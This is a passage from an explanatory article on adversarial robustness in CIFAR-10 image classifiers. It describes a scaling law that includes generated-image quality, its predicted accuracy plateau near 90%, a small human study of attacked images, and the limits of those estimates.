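On CIFAR-10, the best network mislabels 26.3% of pictures under attack. It gets 6.3% wrong before any attack and the other 20% only after an attacker alters them. According to Bunzel, ordinary classifiers label 99.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, so most of the 6.3% error comes from robust training.

### A formula for the loss

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far more computation could take this method. They looked for a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from the size of the network and its training set. Theirs also includes the quality of the generated images, measured by FID (Fréchet inception distance). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images as another network represents them, and 0 is a perfect match. With their fitted constants, the formula is

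loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89 × (1 + FID)^(−0.28)/D^0.23 + 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

where N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training pictures. The loss combines the error on clean pictures with a penalty for changing the answer under attack.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third depends on neither, so it sets a floor. Poorer images raise the floor and leave less for extra data to remove, which is why the exponent in the second term is negative.

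They fitted the constants in two stages. First they trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on five amounts of data from their best generator, ranging from 5 million to 100 million images. These 40 runs fixed every constant except the two exponents on (1 + FID). They then fitted those exponents using images of three other qualities, which they produced by changing the number of steps a diffusion model took. The formula accurately predicted the losses on two further sets of images held out of the fit.

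According to the formula, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network and too few pictures. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more pictures and scored 71.59%, compared with Wang and colleagues' 70.69%.

For the record-holding network, which has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million images (some of them repeats), the three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. The third term, the floor, already makes up most of the loss. Halving the first term would take a network about 18 times as large, and halving the second about 20 times as many images.

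Bartoldson and colleagues converted losses into accuracies with a straight line fitted to their results: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. This is accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, and it tends to be about one percentage point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. Current images have an FID of 1.65, and the published constants give the following predictions.

| Training computation | Images | Loss | Accuracy |
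|---|---|---|---|
| Record network, about 10^21 operations | Current | 0.70 | 74% |
| 10^25 operations | Current | 0.61 | 80% |
| Unlimited | Current | 0.56 | 84% |
| 10^25 operations | Perfect | 0.53 | 86% |
| 10^30 operations | Perfect | 0.49 | 89% |
| Unlimited | Perfect | 0.48 | 90% |

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human robustness would take roughly 10^30 operations, even with unlimited perfect images. 25,000 high-end processors would need about 3,000 years to do this. Attacking every image makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. They conclude that progress needs better algorithms and network designs, and that perfect robustness is impossible at this perturbation budget.

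### Pictures that people misread too

A floor in a fitted formula could come from an error in the formula or from the task itself. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions, marking their confidence as high or low, and then labelled the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

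The people classified 64% of the attacked pictures correctly on average, about 25 points lower than on the originals. GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. If people also classified the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, as the network did, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or one did so with high confidence. They found 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most raters gave the same wrong label as the network. One published example started as a horse and now looks like a dog. The other invalid pictures showed no clear object. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

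The panel was very small, with three raters from one team, and they knew what the study was about. The rule for validity is also fairly crude. If a picture looks equally like a cat and a dog, and each rater picks one at random with low confidence, at least two of the four will be right 69% of the time, so most such pictures would count as valid. A larger panel could change the figure of 727 substantially in either direction.

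The 90.46% figure probably overestimates human robustness. It assumes that people make no mistakes on the other 7,371 pictures. More importantly, AutoAttack generated these perturbations to fool a particular network, and as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge, the figure doesn't show how well people would do against perturbations designed to fool humans.

The attack also did not cause all of the human errors. The raters misclassified roughly 11% of the originals, or about 300 pictures. So about 3 of the 9.5 points that people lose in this estimate would be lost even without an attack, because those pictures were hard to begin with.

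The 79.49% figure may also be inaccurate, because removing a picture when one attacked version is invalid assumes that the attacker had no valid alternative. A weaker or different perturbation might have fooled the network and left the object recognisable. The network's robust accuracy against valid attacks would still be 73.71% if the attacker could do this for all 727 pictures, and about 81% if it could do so for none of them. Finding the actual figure would require attacking those pictures again under a rule that keeps them recognisable.

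Still, the study suggests that a budget of 8/255 fails to preserve the label for several per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures.

### Whether the plateau belongs to the images

Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the predicted plateau and the human estimate are both close to 90%, and they take each as support for the other. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the plateau is predicted for a future network under attacks designed for it, while the human figure comes from people looking at attacks designed for a different network. Earlier work they cite found that attacks on more robust networks fool people more often. If so, the human figure would fall as networks improved, and the two numbers would no longer match.

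The plateau also depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues tried three approaches. The simplest fits a power law, with no floor, to the lowest loss at each level of computation. For images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 operations, which corresponds to 88% accuracy. The second formula has a floor and predicts a loss of 0.61, or 80% accuracy. Even with unlimited computation, it predicts less than 88% for these images. The third approach also has a floor but treats image quality differently, and it puts the plateau for perfect images at about 87%.

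The experiments don't show which curve is right because they stop far short of the region where the curves separate. The largest run used to fit the formula took about 2.5 × 10^20 operations, and 10^30 is four billion times as many. The conversion from loss to accuracy is also an extrapolation, using a straight line that reaches 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34. Lower losses are possible, so the true relation must bend somewhere. If it bends before the loss falls to 0.48, the plateau is lower than 90%.

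The prediction for perfect images also assumes an unlimited supply of new pictures that are as good as real ones, and a low FID alone doesn't show that a generator provides this. A generator that copied the training photographs would have an FID close to 0 but add nothing to the training set.

Even if the curve does level off near 90%, it describes only WideResNets trained with the same loss and the same ten-step attack. Bartoldson and colleagues found that this attack can produce invalid pictures, so the network sometimes learns to label an image "horse" when it looks like a dog. Removing such pictures, or adding a signal like the diffusion representations tested in 2026, might change where the curve levels off, and the formula has no term for either. The plateau, like the 82% estimate that accounts for ambiguous labels, is best read as a forecast for current methods.

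Human errors don't establish a limit for machines either. If an altered horse looks like a dog to everyone, a classifier could still answer "horse", as the benchmark requires, provided that an attacker couldn't produce the same image from a real picture of a dog. The optimal-loss bounds showed that no two known CIFAR-10 images of different classes can be turned into the same image at 8/255. But such a classifier would disagree with everyone who looked at the altered horse, and it isn't clear why anyone would want that.

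Bartoldson and colleagues therefore recommend having people remove invalid pictures from the benchmark, and they call for attacks that can produce only valid ones. Restricting attacks in this way would take options away from the attacker without adding any, so the limit on robust accuracy would be at least as high as it is now. But the restriction requires deciding whether a picture still shows a horse, which is the problem the classifier is supposed to solve.
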